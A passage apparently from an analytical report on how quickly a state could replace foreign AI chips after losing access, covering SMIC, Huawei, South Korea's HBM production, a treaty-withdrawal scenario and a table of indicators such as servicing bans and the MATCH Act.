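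The cut-off was also incomplete, which gave Huawei advantages that another state's companies might not have. According to CSIS, Huawei probably designed the Mate 60 Pro's chip with pirated American software. Other Chinese phone companies, such as Xiaomi and Oppo, could still buy from TSMC, which left more of SMIC's capacity for Huawei. If every Chinese company had lost access to TSMC, SMIC would have had to divide that capacity among them.

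A state without an advanced foundry would first have to go through much of what SMIC did between 2000 and 2019. It might move faster, since SMIC faced no threat of a cut-off for most of those years. But the two-year figure for a new factory would be a poor guide, because it comes from companies that mostly knew how to run one. The state also couldn't count on a new way of making chips without giant factories. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, considers such a method unlikely in the near term because new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature.

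South Korea is an exception. If it lost Nvidia's chips but kept its foreign tools, it might well replace the chips faster than China did. It makes much of the world's HBM, and Samsung has been manufacturing at 3 nm since 2022, so its main problems would be chip design and software.

A state can become better able to replace foreign AI chips before it loses access to them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) warns that a country could join a treaty, build up its own AI chip industry and then withdraw. It would then need almost no time to replace foreign chips, however long it would have needed when it signed.

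### What should change the estimate

The best evidence about domestic chipmaking tools will come from their use in factories. The AI Futures Project would give far more weight to SMIC using many Yuliangsheng machines than to SMEE announcing a breakthrough. Tom's Hardware similarly looks for production wafers made on one of Aishengna's machines, with published figures for speed and yield.

| Indicator | What it should change |
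|---|---|
| Chinese lithography machines printing chips for sale, at a known speed and yield | Shorten the stage for domestic tools, especially if the chips are 7 nm |
| Aishengna delivering close to 20 machines in 2027 | Shorten it slightly, and more if the machines no longer need Japanese parts |
| The US, the Netherlands and Japan banning servicing | Raise the probability of losing the tools |
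| Imported machines still running well a few years after a servicing ban | Make the case without servicing less severe |
| Larger dies in Huawei's next AI chips | Shorten the yield stage, since large dies make sense only if enough of them work |
| A teardown finding Chinese HBM in the Ascend 950DT | Shorten the memory stage |
| Huawei bringing forward a launch, as it did with the 960DT | Very little until customers have the chip |

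The servicing ban has the largest effect in the example, where the median is five or ten years depending on whether the ban is in place. The MATCH Act would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to join such a ban. The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November 2026 (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026), which makes a joint ban less likely. Chinese factories are preparing for one anyway by repairing older ASML machines with independent engineers and grey-market parts.
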